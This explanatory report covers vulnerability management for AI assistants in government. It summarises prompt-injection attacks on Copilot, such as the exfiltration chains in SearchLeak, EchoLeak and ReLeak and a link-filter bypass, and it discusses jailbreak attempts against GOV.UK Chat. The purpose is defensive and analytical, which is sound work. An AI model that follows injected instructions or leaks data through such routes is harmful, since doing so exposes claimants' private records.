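GitHub's advisory database is most useful for open-source packages, including the libraries that connect models to tools. Advisories that GitHub has reviewed give the range of affected versions and the first fixed one, so software can automatically check them against the packages a team has installed. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, runs its own database. SearchLeak appears there as EUVD-2026-34334, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists a CVE number, an EU number and a GitHub number for another Copilot flaw, so anyone counting entries across the databases would count that flaw three times.

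Vendors also publish bulletins, which are often the original source for the other databases and may contain instructions that the copies leave out. For both SearchLeak and CoSnitch, Microsoft states in its bulletin that customers don't need to do anything.

MITRE ATLAS describes techniques for attacking AI systems and includes case studies of past attacks. OWASP publishes a top ten of risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection in first place. Both lists can help a team draw up its threat model, but they have a different purpose from vulnerability advisories. A department can't tell from an ATLAS technique entry whether the version of a product it runs has a flaw.

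MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) connects the two kinds of list. It classifies types of mistake, and a CVE record cites the type that applies. CWE-1427, added in 2024, covers failure to neutralise input used in a language model's prompt. Microsoft filed both SearchLeak and CoSnitch under CWE-77, the much older entry for command injection, so a search under CWE-1427 would miss two of the best-known examples. Software that reads the classification may also need updating, because MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced a new version for 28 October with changes that break compatibility.

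### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

The number of records rose from 3,009 in November 2025 to 17,223 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Its monthly figures add up to about 109,300 for 2026 by 5 December, more than twice the 47,800 for all of 2025. In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast about 66,000 for the year, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported. The total passed that forecast in September.

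CVE counts differ slightly because organisations include different records. On 13 November, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 for the year, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

Numbering authorities reserve CVE numbers in advance and leave some unused, so the digits in an identifier do not show how many records have been published. Rijo's article of 21 October uses CVE-2026-109618 as an example, though Epoch AI's figures show fewer than 89,000 published records by the end of that month. One of the ReLeak numbers is CVE-2026-124132, well above the total for the year so far. The numbers also do not show the order of publication. CoSnitch has a lower number than SearchLeak, but its record appeared almost eleven weeks later.

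AI tools account for much of the growth, but nobody has measured how much. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to these tools. The timing supports this, since records rose sharply around April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities on its own and gave selected partners access to it. Epoch AI (2026) found that by July, large vendors and open-source projects were publishing about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws a month, around five times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

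At 2025's average rate, there would have been roughly 44,000 records by the end of November 2026 instead of 106,000. The extra 62,000 are 59% of the total. For AI to account for a majority of all records, as Bressers claims, it would have to be behind nearly all of the increase, or be finding many flaws that people would otherwise have found by hand. Both are possible. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's records, about 0.5%, so most of the AI-assisted discoveries must come from other companies and researchers using such tools.

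APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions other causes: numbering authorities clearing their backlogs, more advisories on GitHub, and closer attention to open-source projects that few people had examined before. A policy change can also raise the count. In 2024 the Linux developers became a numbering authority and began assigning identifiers to thousands of routine bug fixes.

More records do not necessarily mean more danger. Vendors' own security staff found many of the new flaws, and CISA's catalogue showed no rise in the number of exploited flaws by July (Carrier Management, 2026). But CISA added 30 entries in August, compared with a three-year average of about 19 a month (SOCRadar, *CVE trends*, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026), so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google Threat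 Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

VulnCheck found that the exploited share of flaws has stayed at about 1.4%, but the total has doubled, so about twice as many flaws are now exploited.

### What the US database now leaves out

NIST used to try to analyse every record. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). At the 2025 rate, NIST could analyse about 3,500 records a month, a fifth of the number published in November.

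Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that affect US federal systems, and flaws in software that an earlier US executive order treats as critical (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). All other records still appear in the NVD, but with the status "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category (NIST, 2026). Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw, which NIST says it will do only as resources allow.

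NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. It still makes exceptions, since it added its own score to SearchLeak almost two months after this change. But for most new flaws, the only score will come from the numbering authority, which is often the vendor. About 9% of the records published in November had no score at all, by Epoch AI's count.

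These priorities suit a US federal agency better than a benefits department elsewhere. A small open-source library that links a model to a case system may not be in federal use or count as critical software. The record of a flaw in that library could go months without a product list, and a scanner that relies on the NVD to match flaws to products might never raise an alert. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA set out a framework in September for improving the quality of CVE data. If numbering authorities supplied complete records, NIST's analysis would matter less.

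### What gets recorded at each layer

Flaws in customer-installed software routinely receive CVE identifiers. CVE-2023-29374, for example, concerns LangChain, the library that the GOV.UK Chat team used in its first prototype. One of LangChain's functions used a model to turn a mathematical question into Python code and then ran whatever the model produced. A prompt injection could therefore make the library run an attacker's code. The record identifies the affected versions of LangChain and does not attribute the flaw to the model. The library's developers could remove the danger by changing how it ran the code, even if the model remained just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

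Traditional vendors publish such flaws in large numbers. Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 of them, according to *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Nair, 2026). The June release had set a record with 206.

Whether a flaw in a cloud service is published depends largely on the vendor. Microsoft assigns numbers to some flaws that it has already repaired on its own servers, which its bulletins say is "to provide further transparency". It tagged SearchLeak as a flaw in a service that only the vendor hosts. The platforms on which departments run models can have serious flaws of this kind. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Microsoft repaired a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0 in Azure AI Foundry, its platform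 for building AI applications. Nobody had observed attackers using it. If a provider repairs such a flaw and publishes nothing, its customers will probably never know that it existed.

A model's susceptibility to prompt injection rarely, if ever, gets its own record. The Copilot records name Copilot, not the model behind it. The test results in a developer's system card are the nearest equivalent, but they have no identifiers that a scanner could match to a department's software.

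### Is a model's behaviour a vulnerability?

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An injection that steals emails fits this definition. Reddy and Gujral note that EchoLeak, which depended on such an injection, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. People disagree about whether the model's tendency to follow injected instructions should count as a flaw independently of the product that gave the model access to the emails.

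The case against issuing advisories for prompt injection in models is mainly practical. An advisory is useful because it identifies which versions have a flaw. No general-purpose model is immune to injection, so an accurate advisory would list them all and offer no complete fix. It is also hard to define what counts as one flaw, and a separate record for each successful wording would overwhelm a system that is already overloaded.

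CVSS scores would also be hard to assign, because the formula requires values for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. These depend on what the application lets the model do, so the same model could need a different score in every product. On this view the flaw belongs to the application, as it did with LangChain, and the application's developer is the one who can fix it.

Supporters of recording model behaviour can point to Copilot. SearchLeak and ReLeak's image attack have separate records, each describing a closed case. A customer who reads them one at a time could easily miss that the two attacks had the same cause and used the same relay. A provider can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If the new model resists injection less well, customers have good reason to want a notice. Without an identifier, such a weakness can't enter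 CISA's catalogue, even if attackers are exploiting it.

The objections are strongest against recording the general weakness, which a developer can describe in a model's documentation, and much weaker against recording a specific failure. Suppose a new version obeys instructions hidden in spreadsheet comments in 60% of attempts, while the previous version did so in 2%. A report could identify the affected version and describe a test that others can repeat, and the provider would have a realistic chance of fixing the failure. The report would have to include the number of attempts and the model's settings, because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. The provider would also need to keep the affected version available so that others could confirm the result.

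*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a separate system for reporting flaws in AI systems. It would have a standard report form, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. The centre would help because an injection that works on one company's model often works on another's, and someone who reports it to one vendor has no easy way to warn the rest. The proposal also covers problems other than security flaws, such as biased answers, which the CVE list was not meant to handle.

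Public logs of AI incidents accept a wider range of problems, but they are a poor substitute for advisories. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports and uses AI to summarise them. Its entry on CoSnitch, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, lists both Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected, whereas Microsoft's record names only the web version of Copilot and Sri Lanka CERT names only the consumer edition. The entry also treats the researchers' demonstration as a sign of "realized harm", although Varonis found no evidence of abuse. A department that relied on the entry might investigate a breach of an office product that CoSnitch did not affect.

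## How does a team keep up with security updates for the models it uses?

The benefits department can install a fix for most software soon after it appears. In March 2026, the UK Government warned that language models aren't patched overnight, because their makers take a long time to train, adjust and test each release. Tests and safeguards also rarely carry over intact to a new version of a model or to another vendor's model.

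The department therefore has to handle the model differently from the software around it. Libraries and servers get frequent patches, some of them urgent. Models are replaced less often, usually because the provider is withdrawing the old one, and the new model may follow injected instructions that the old one ignored.

### An inventory of the assistant

To tell whether an advisory applies to the correspondence assistant, the department has to know exactly what the assistant runs on. A comprehensive inventory is one of the requirements in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary. The details worth recording are those that someone will need in a hurry:

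| What to record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, and the platform it runs on | When does this model retire? |
| Version of every library and server | Do the affected versions in an advisory include this one? |
| Every prompt, with the date and author of each change | Did the prompt change between a good test result and a bad one? |
| Every tool, with its permissions | What could an attacker have reached? |
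| Owner of each item | Who has to act? |

If the department hosts a model itself, it should also record the model file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The code requires developers to publish these hashes for the model components they give to others.

Suppliers can provide part of this information in a software bill of materials, or SBOM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines it as a "nested inventory", so it also covers components inside other components, which are easy to overlook. For example, a serious flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to language models, became public in April 2026. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* lists several Red Hat products under the flaw, including OpenShift AI. A department could have bought one of these products and run LiteLLM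 without knowing it.

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. According to CyberMaterial, an AI bill of materials covers models, datasets, software, providers, licences and dependencies, and includes details that an ordinary software bill of materials leaves out, such as a model's fine-tuning history, prompts and search indexes. The list is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help organisations meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. The G7 agencies (2026) note that some countries' laws may already require parts of it.

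ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the list as a guide to what organisations can reasonably expect. The most useful entry for a buyer is probably the name and version of the model inside a product.

### Who repairs what

The division of work depends on how the department obtains the model:

| Route | Who repairs the model and the software that runs it | What the department has to do |
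|---|---|---|
| Public app | The provider | Control what staff may enter, and block the app if necessary |
| Feature inside a bought product | The supplier, which may rely on another company's model | Correct settings and access rights, and ask the supplier about each flaw |
| Provider's API | The provider | Patch its own application and libraries, and change models before the old one retires |
| Managed cloud platform | The cloud company repairs the platform, and the model's maker produces new versions | The same as for an API, and secure the cloud account |
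| Self-hosting | The department | Patch everything, and replace the model file when a better version appears |

The UK code divides duties between Developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and System Operators, who deploy one. A department that builds its own correspondence assistant is both, even if it rents the model, so it has to check for flaws in the libraries its programmers chose rather than wait for a supplier to report them. A department that buys a finished product is usually only a System Operator and needs a contract that obliges the supplier to report flaws and fixes.

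### Where the warnings arrive

Providers send many warnings by email, but not always to the person who needs them. Microsoft emails retirement notices to the owners of a cloud subscription, who may have no part in running the assistant. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check retirement dates themselves instead of relying on email.

The department should therefore name one person to follow the warnings, with a deputy for holidays, and send all notices to a shared mailbox. For the correspondence assistant, that person would follow:

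- the model provider's retirement page and change log
- the security advisories of every open-source library in the inventory
- CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
- alerts from the NCSC and bodies in the same sector, such as NHS Digital
- the newsletter and AI security community listed in the Government Security Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, which also gives an address for questions to the Government AI Security Team.

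Software can also check for model retirements, but the labels can be misleading. Microsoft's documentation calls a model "Deprecated" when existing customers can still use it. In the data Microsoft provides to programs, "Deprecated" means the model has already stopped working and the earlier stage is called "Deprecating", so a script that waits for "Deprecated" would alert the team too late.

### Deciding what to fix first

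The department begins by discarding advisories for software it doesn't run. To rank the rest, it can borrow the four criteria in a directive that CISA (2026) issued to US federal agencies in June:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public
- whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives them.

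If a flaw meets all four, a US agency has three days to repair it and must also check whether an attacker has already got in, according to CyberScoop.

How a team uses the software can matter more than a flaw's high severity score. GitLab's *Advisory Database* gives a score of 9.8 out of 10 to CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running models. The flaw is in all versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, though it affects only deployments that serve a video model. The correspondence assistant handles letters, so the department could leave this patch for its next routine update. It would also have to check the products it has bought, since NVD's record of the flaw includes releases of Red Hat's AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI.

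For an assistant that reads letters, "exposed to the public" has to include the software that processes those letters, as well as servers with an internet address. The library that extracts text from PDF attachments may run inside the department's network, but anyone can send it a file. A flaw in that library deserves the same urgency as one in a public web server.

Some tools repeatedly need urgent patches. One is Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents with little programming. In March 2026 its users had to move to version 1.9.0 to remove CVE-2026-33017, which let an attacker run code with a single web request. Techzine described the choice as patching or shutting down. In July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) reported that versions before 1.9.1 had vulnerabilities and that CISA had added another Langflow flaw to its catalogue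 of exploited ones. A further flaw, which attackers are reportedly exploiting, affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. A prototype built with Langflow and left running would be open to all of these attacks, so the inventory has to include prototypes.

### Pinning software, and an attack through an update

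Version pinning means calling one fixed version of a model or package instead of whatever is newest. For a Python library, the difference is one symbol in a configuration file:

```
litellm>=1.81.16    allows any later version
litellm==1.81.16    allows this version only
```

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The code could steal passwords and keys and maintain access to the computer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building releases. A team with the first line in its file could have installed a malicious version automatically, but the second line would have prevented this. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were also safe because it pins its components.

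LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI did not quarantine them until 13:38, almost three hours after they appeared. A team checking its installation records should use the longer period. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* advises anyone who installed and ran the package to replace every credential it could access, isolate the affected environment and look for unexpected changes. Removing the package isn't enough, because the attacker may already have the credentials.

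Pinning a version also keeps its flaws in place. Version 1.81.16 was unaffected by the March attack but contained the flaw that became known in April. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before installing a routine release, so that others have time to notice a malicious one, and to install security fixes as soon as they pass a quick test.

### Model names that move, and models that retire

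A team can pin a model by using a name that always refers to the same version. Other names are reassigned as new versions come out. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that it switched to new versions in June, August and October 2026. An application using that name would have changed models three times without anyone in the department editing its code. OpenAI recommends other models for live services.

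A date in a model's name usually means the version is fixed, but a name without a date may also refer to a fixed version. Anthropic's newer models, such as "claude-opus-5-5", have no date in their names, so the team has to check the provider's documentation to see whether the version behind a name can change.

A provider may change the software around a model without changing the model's name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept the same names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Although the fix was for quality rather than security, it could change how an assistant reads a scanned letter, including any instructions hidden in it.

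Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 under both its general name and its dated one. After retirement, requests to a model normally fail. The notice periods vary:

| Platform | Warning | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised ones, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Shorter if there is a safety or compliance concern |
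| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Amazon Bedrock and one Google service set their own dates |
| Microsoft Foundry | Retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with an email at least 60 days before | Emergency retirement if a model has a security problem |
| Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies | At least 2 weeks before a new version becomes the default | Usually one version at a time, with a 30-day overlap |

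A team should plan from the retirement date listed for its own model, because the general policy can be a poor guide. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. On 23 November, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, which gave teams 60 days, including Christmas, to choose a replacement, adapt the prompts and test the assistant.

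A model can go out of date quickly. GOV.UK Chat was using Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025, and Anthropic retired that model from its own platforms in June 2026, though the date may have been different on Amazon Bedrock.

On Azure, customers can set a standard deployment to move to each new default version, to move only when its current version retires, or to never move and stop working at retirement. An automatic move can be large. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. For the correspondence assistant, stopping is the safer choice, because caseworkers can write letters themselves for a few days, while an untested model might put the wrong person's details in a reply. A service that people rely on in an emergency might have to choose differently.

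### Testing again, and keeping a way back

The department should repeat its injection and leakage tests after any change to the model, prompts, libraries, tools or permissions. Testers can use the threat model to write letters that try to extract another claimant's details, place data in an image address or distort a summary. They can then run the same letters on the old and new versions. They should also include ordinary letters to check that the assistant still works properly.

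Small tests can miss a real change. With 50 hostile letters, a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 6% means three successes instead of one, which could easily be chance. Running each letter several times helps, because a model can give different answers to the same text. Developers used to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic removed it in the October 2026 version of its API, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values for it. Repeated runs don't test new wordings, so testers should also keep adding letters based on recent attacks.

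When a team changes models, safeguards in ordinary software carry over better than those that depend on the model's behaviour. The search software should refuse requests for another claimant's file whichever model is in use, and testers can check this without a model by sending it forbidden requests directly. Output filters need more care because a new model may write links in a notation that the existing filter doesn't recognise. In EchoLeak, Copilot's link filter missed links written in a notation it wasn't built to detect.

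The department should keep the tests and prompts in its own files. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its hosted evaluation tool and its store of reusable prompts on 30 November. Anyone whose only copies were there had to move them within six months, possibly while also changing models.

If a new version fails after launch, the department needs to return to one that worked. The simplest way to allow this is to run the old and new deployments side by side, move a small share of letters to the new one, and delete the old one only after a few weeks. Each saved version should include the model name, prompts, libraries and settings, because a prompt written for the new model may work badly with the old one. The department can't return to the old model once the provider retires it, and on Azure Government the usual 30-day overlap leaves little time to find a problem. The department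 also needs a plan for switching the assistant off and answering letters by hand.

### A server-side fix: SearchLeak

Suppose the department had bought its assistant as part of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, with access to caseworkers' mail and case documents. Microsoft had already fixed its own servers when it published its record of SearchLeak, the one-click attack, on 4 June 2026. The department would have had nothing to install, but it would still have had to find out whether anyone had used the flaw against it.

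The department could ask Microsoft when the flaw first appeared, when the fix reached the department's service, and whether Microsoft's logs showed suspicious requests from the department's accounts. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April, so it probably knew of the flaw at least five weeks before customers did.

From 15 June, when Varonis described the attack, the department could also search its own logs for signs of it. Staff could look for emails containing links to Copilot's search page with a long query in the address, followed by a request from the recipient's computer to Bing's image search. Many network logs record only the name of a site, because encryption hides the rest of the address, so the team might need browser histories or Copilot's record of prompts. A prompt that the caseworker doesn't remember typing would be a strong clue. If the department kept its logs for only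 30 days, a search on 15 June would reach back only to 16 May, so finding nothing would not rule out an earlier attack.

Narrowing access would limit the next theft, though it would not undo a past one. The department could exclude unneeded case folders from Copilot's search and give Copilot only to staff who used it. This would have been worthwhile even though the advisory called for no action, because ReLeak found new ways to get data out that summer.

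### A flaw in self-hosted software: LiteLLM

Suppose the department had built the assistant itself, with LiteLLM as its gateway. The gateway receives each request, checks the caller's key against a database and forwards the request to a model provider. Suppose also that in April 2026 the department was running version 1.83.0, which LiteLLM had released as a safe version after the March attack.

Later that month, LiteLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-42208. The gateway had pasted the caller's key into the text of a database command instead of passing it separately, as The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) explains. This was ordinary SQL injection. An attacker without an account could send a crafted key, read the gateway's database and possibly change it. The department would work through the advisory like this:

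1. **Compare versions.** Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, give the affected range as 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, which includes 1.83.0.
2. **Check exposure.** If only the assistant's own server can contact the gateway, an outsider can't send it a crafted key directly. If the gateway is open to the internet, the department should assume that attackers will find it.
3. **Patch.** Version 1.83.7 contains the repair, and the developers recommend 1.83.10-stable. If the department can't upgrade at once, it can block outside access or switch the gateway off.
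4. **Look for a break-in.** If an untrusted network could reach the gateway, Dholakia and Jaffer recommend reviewing the database's query history, and they supply a search for this. A patch doesn't cancel stolen keys, so the department should replace any that an attacker may have read.
5. **Test, and change the way back.** The old version 1.83.0 is no longer safe to restore. The department has to save a repaired version in its place.

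Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. CISA added it to its catalogue on 8 May and gave federal agencies until 11 May to act, according to CVE Reference's *CVE-2026-42208*. The Hacker News had reported the attacks on 29 April, so a team that waited for the catalogue would have lost at least nine days. A listing is a good reason to hurry, but a team whose system is exposed has good reason to act before one appears.

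### What codes and directives require

Under the UK code, Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who must pass the updates on to users. When an update isn't possible, Developers need a contingency plan. Both groups must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and System Operators must tell users before updating a model. For the correspondence assistant, that means telling caseworkers in advance, so they know to read the drafts more carefully for a while.

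The code uses "should" for recommendations, which are weaker than requirements. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help System Operators prepare for model changes, for example by offering early access and versioned APIs.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turns the code into a European standard with almost the same wording. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The standard widens the definition of a System Operator to include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance, so a contractor that only maintains the assistant would have duties too. Neither the code nor the standard sets a deadline in days or defines a "major"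 update, so a department that wants firm dates has to put them in its contracts.

The US directive does set deadlines, which federal agencies must start following by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use. FedRAMP's matching rules for cloud providers become compulsory on the same day, almost six months earlier than planned. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. Providers that don't comply with the rules can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The directive doesn't bind other contractors directly, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems.

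These deadlines apply to vulnerabilities in products, so the directive is unlikely to set a date for fixing a new model that follows hidden instructions more often than the old one. The UK code and the ETSI standard do require an evaluation before the department uses the new model, but they let the department decide what result is good enough.

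## When do governments accept the remaining risk?

No filter, permission rule or update eliminates the risk of prompt injection, so someone in the benefits department has to decide whether the correspondence assistant is safe enough to use. David C wants the people responsible for this risk to know that no product will remove it, and he tells buyers to beware of suppliers who claim to "stop" injection. He thinks a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

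David C's caution comes partly from the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave if organisations build language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

The UK Government similarly advises in its playbook against public chatbots unless the department can accept the risk of direct injection, and it wants a person to review any irreversible action. Staff can't check each chatbot answer before the user reads it, so the department has to test the chatbot thoroughly before launch and keep checking it afterwards.

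In November 2024, the team behind GOV.UK Chat argued for going ahead. DSIT acknowledged that no language model is immune to jailbreaking and that the team had already seen it in its own tests. But the team argued that an ordinary user was very unlikely to see a harmful answer, because only people who tried to get one would receive it, and that trials with the public would help it find weaknesses.

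This argument works for a chatbot that searches public pages and shows each answer only to the person who asked. It is much weaker for an assistant that reads letters, because the injection harms someone other than the person who wrote it. David C and the GOV.UK Chat team could therefore both be right about a chatbot that only answers questions. Services that hold private data or can take actions are harder cases.

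### GOV.UK Chat, from a dozen users to a public launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that builds GOV.UK Chat, widened access in stages:

| Stage | Users | Permitted questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | A dozen, then up to 1,000 by invitation | Anything in the GOV.UK pages it searched | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| November 2024 | 10,136 | Business, including tax and support | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
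| October 2025 | 641, in a test version of the app | Anything in GOV.UK guidance | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| From 26 March 2026 | Anyone who signs in to the app and opts in | The same | Claude models |

Before any outsiders used the first version, officials from across government tried to make it misbehave, an exercise called red teaming. They found some weaknesses, and the team added safeguards. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that in the trial that followed, the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. That trust would also make a false answer produced by a prompt injection more convincing.

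Further red teaming exposed problems that the developers didn't think they could fix by rewording the prompt, so in July 2024 they decided to check each answer before showing it (*Output guardrails*, 2024). For the next trial, the Government Digital Service (GDS) linked to the chatbot from selected business pages and limited the number of users with a waiting list (GDS, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Ministers warned the public that they could not "predict and fully control every response" (UK government, *Government's experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*).

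GOV.UK Chat now uses one call to a language model to decide whether a question is a jailbreak attempt and another to look for personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric in the answer, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. Clever wording could fool either check, but the chatbot still can't open anyone's records or take actions.

Before the October 2025 pilot, the team commissioned tests from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and completed an IT Health Check, a security test of the service. According to DSIT, both showed that the chatbot was resilient overall, but neither could rule out a successful jailbreak. GDS limited the pilot to 2,000 users and withdrew access after four weeks.

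*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026) reports that users made 508 jailbreak attempts during the 2024 and 2025 pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and that the safeguards blocked them all. This is encouraging, but 508 blocked attempts can't rule out a true success rate of about 0.5%. GDS also doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If it relied on the jailbreak check, an attempt that got past the check might not appear in the total. Members of the public also test the safeguards less severely than adaptive attackers would.

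Ordinary mistakes are a much larger part of the risk that GDS accepted. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest test to 90%. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones. Even so, the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release in March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If it answered most of them with 90% accuracy, more than a thousand answers would have fallen short of those standards.

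The Government Digital Service (GDS) formally launched the chatbot on 14 May, when the app had about 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Three months later, it still called the chatbot "experimental" (GDS, 2026, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*).

The published documents describe what the tests found, but they reveal little about who approved each step and don't explain why someone judged the remaining risk acceptable. DSIT's record names the Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the project. Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, publicly backed the November 2024 trial. Before the 2026 release, GDS wrote that the pilots had made the team "confident" enough to widen access, but it didn't name an approving official.

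GDS's plans would change that risk. It is experimenting with agents that act on a user's behalf, and wants to hand some conversations to advisers in other departments. Both could bring personal information into a service that now works without it, so the results of the pilots wouldn't be enough to justify either change. GDS is also considering showing each answer while the model is still generating it. Users liked this in tests, but the team would have to redesign some of the guardrails. Displaying unfinished answers was one of the weaknesses behind SearchLeak.

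The US government's America.gov chatbot opened on 29 September 2026 and at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it soon stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation about political interference. The case shows how quickly an operator can change what a public chatbot will answer, though it wasn't a security incident. Unless the operator publishes a reason, users can't tell whether a restriction is a safety measure.

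### One parliament switches AI off, another lifts a ban

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled AI features on the work devices of members and their staff. Its technical support desk said in an internal email that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could do itself. The Parliament was still working out how much data the providers received, and considered it safer to keep the features off until it knew, according to Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) describes the decision as a precaution and mentions no actual harm.

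The European Parliament was concerned about data leaking to providers. Its restriction covered built-in writing tools and assistants but not most third-party apps, according to Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns*. A member could probably still paste a confidential document into a chatbot app. The restriction makes most sense as a way to stop features from sending data without the user's knowledge. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* calls it temporary.

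The US House of Representatives banned staff from using Microsoft Copilot in March 2024 because of a similar worry. Its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, said Copilot might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). The House had already banned the free version of ChatGPT in June 2023 while allowing limited use of the paid one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

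About 18 months later the House reversed the ban. It offered up to 6,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences for a year, with "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). Technical staff began testing in June 2025, and early adopters and leadership staff followed in September. FedScoop calls the arrangement a pilot.

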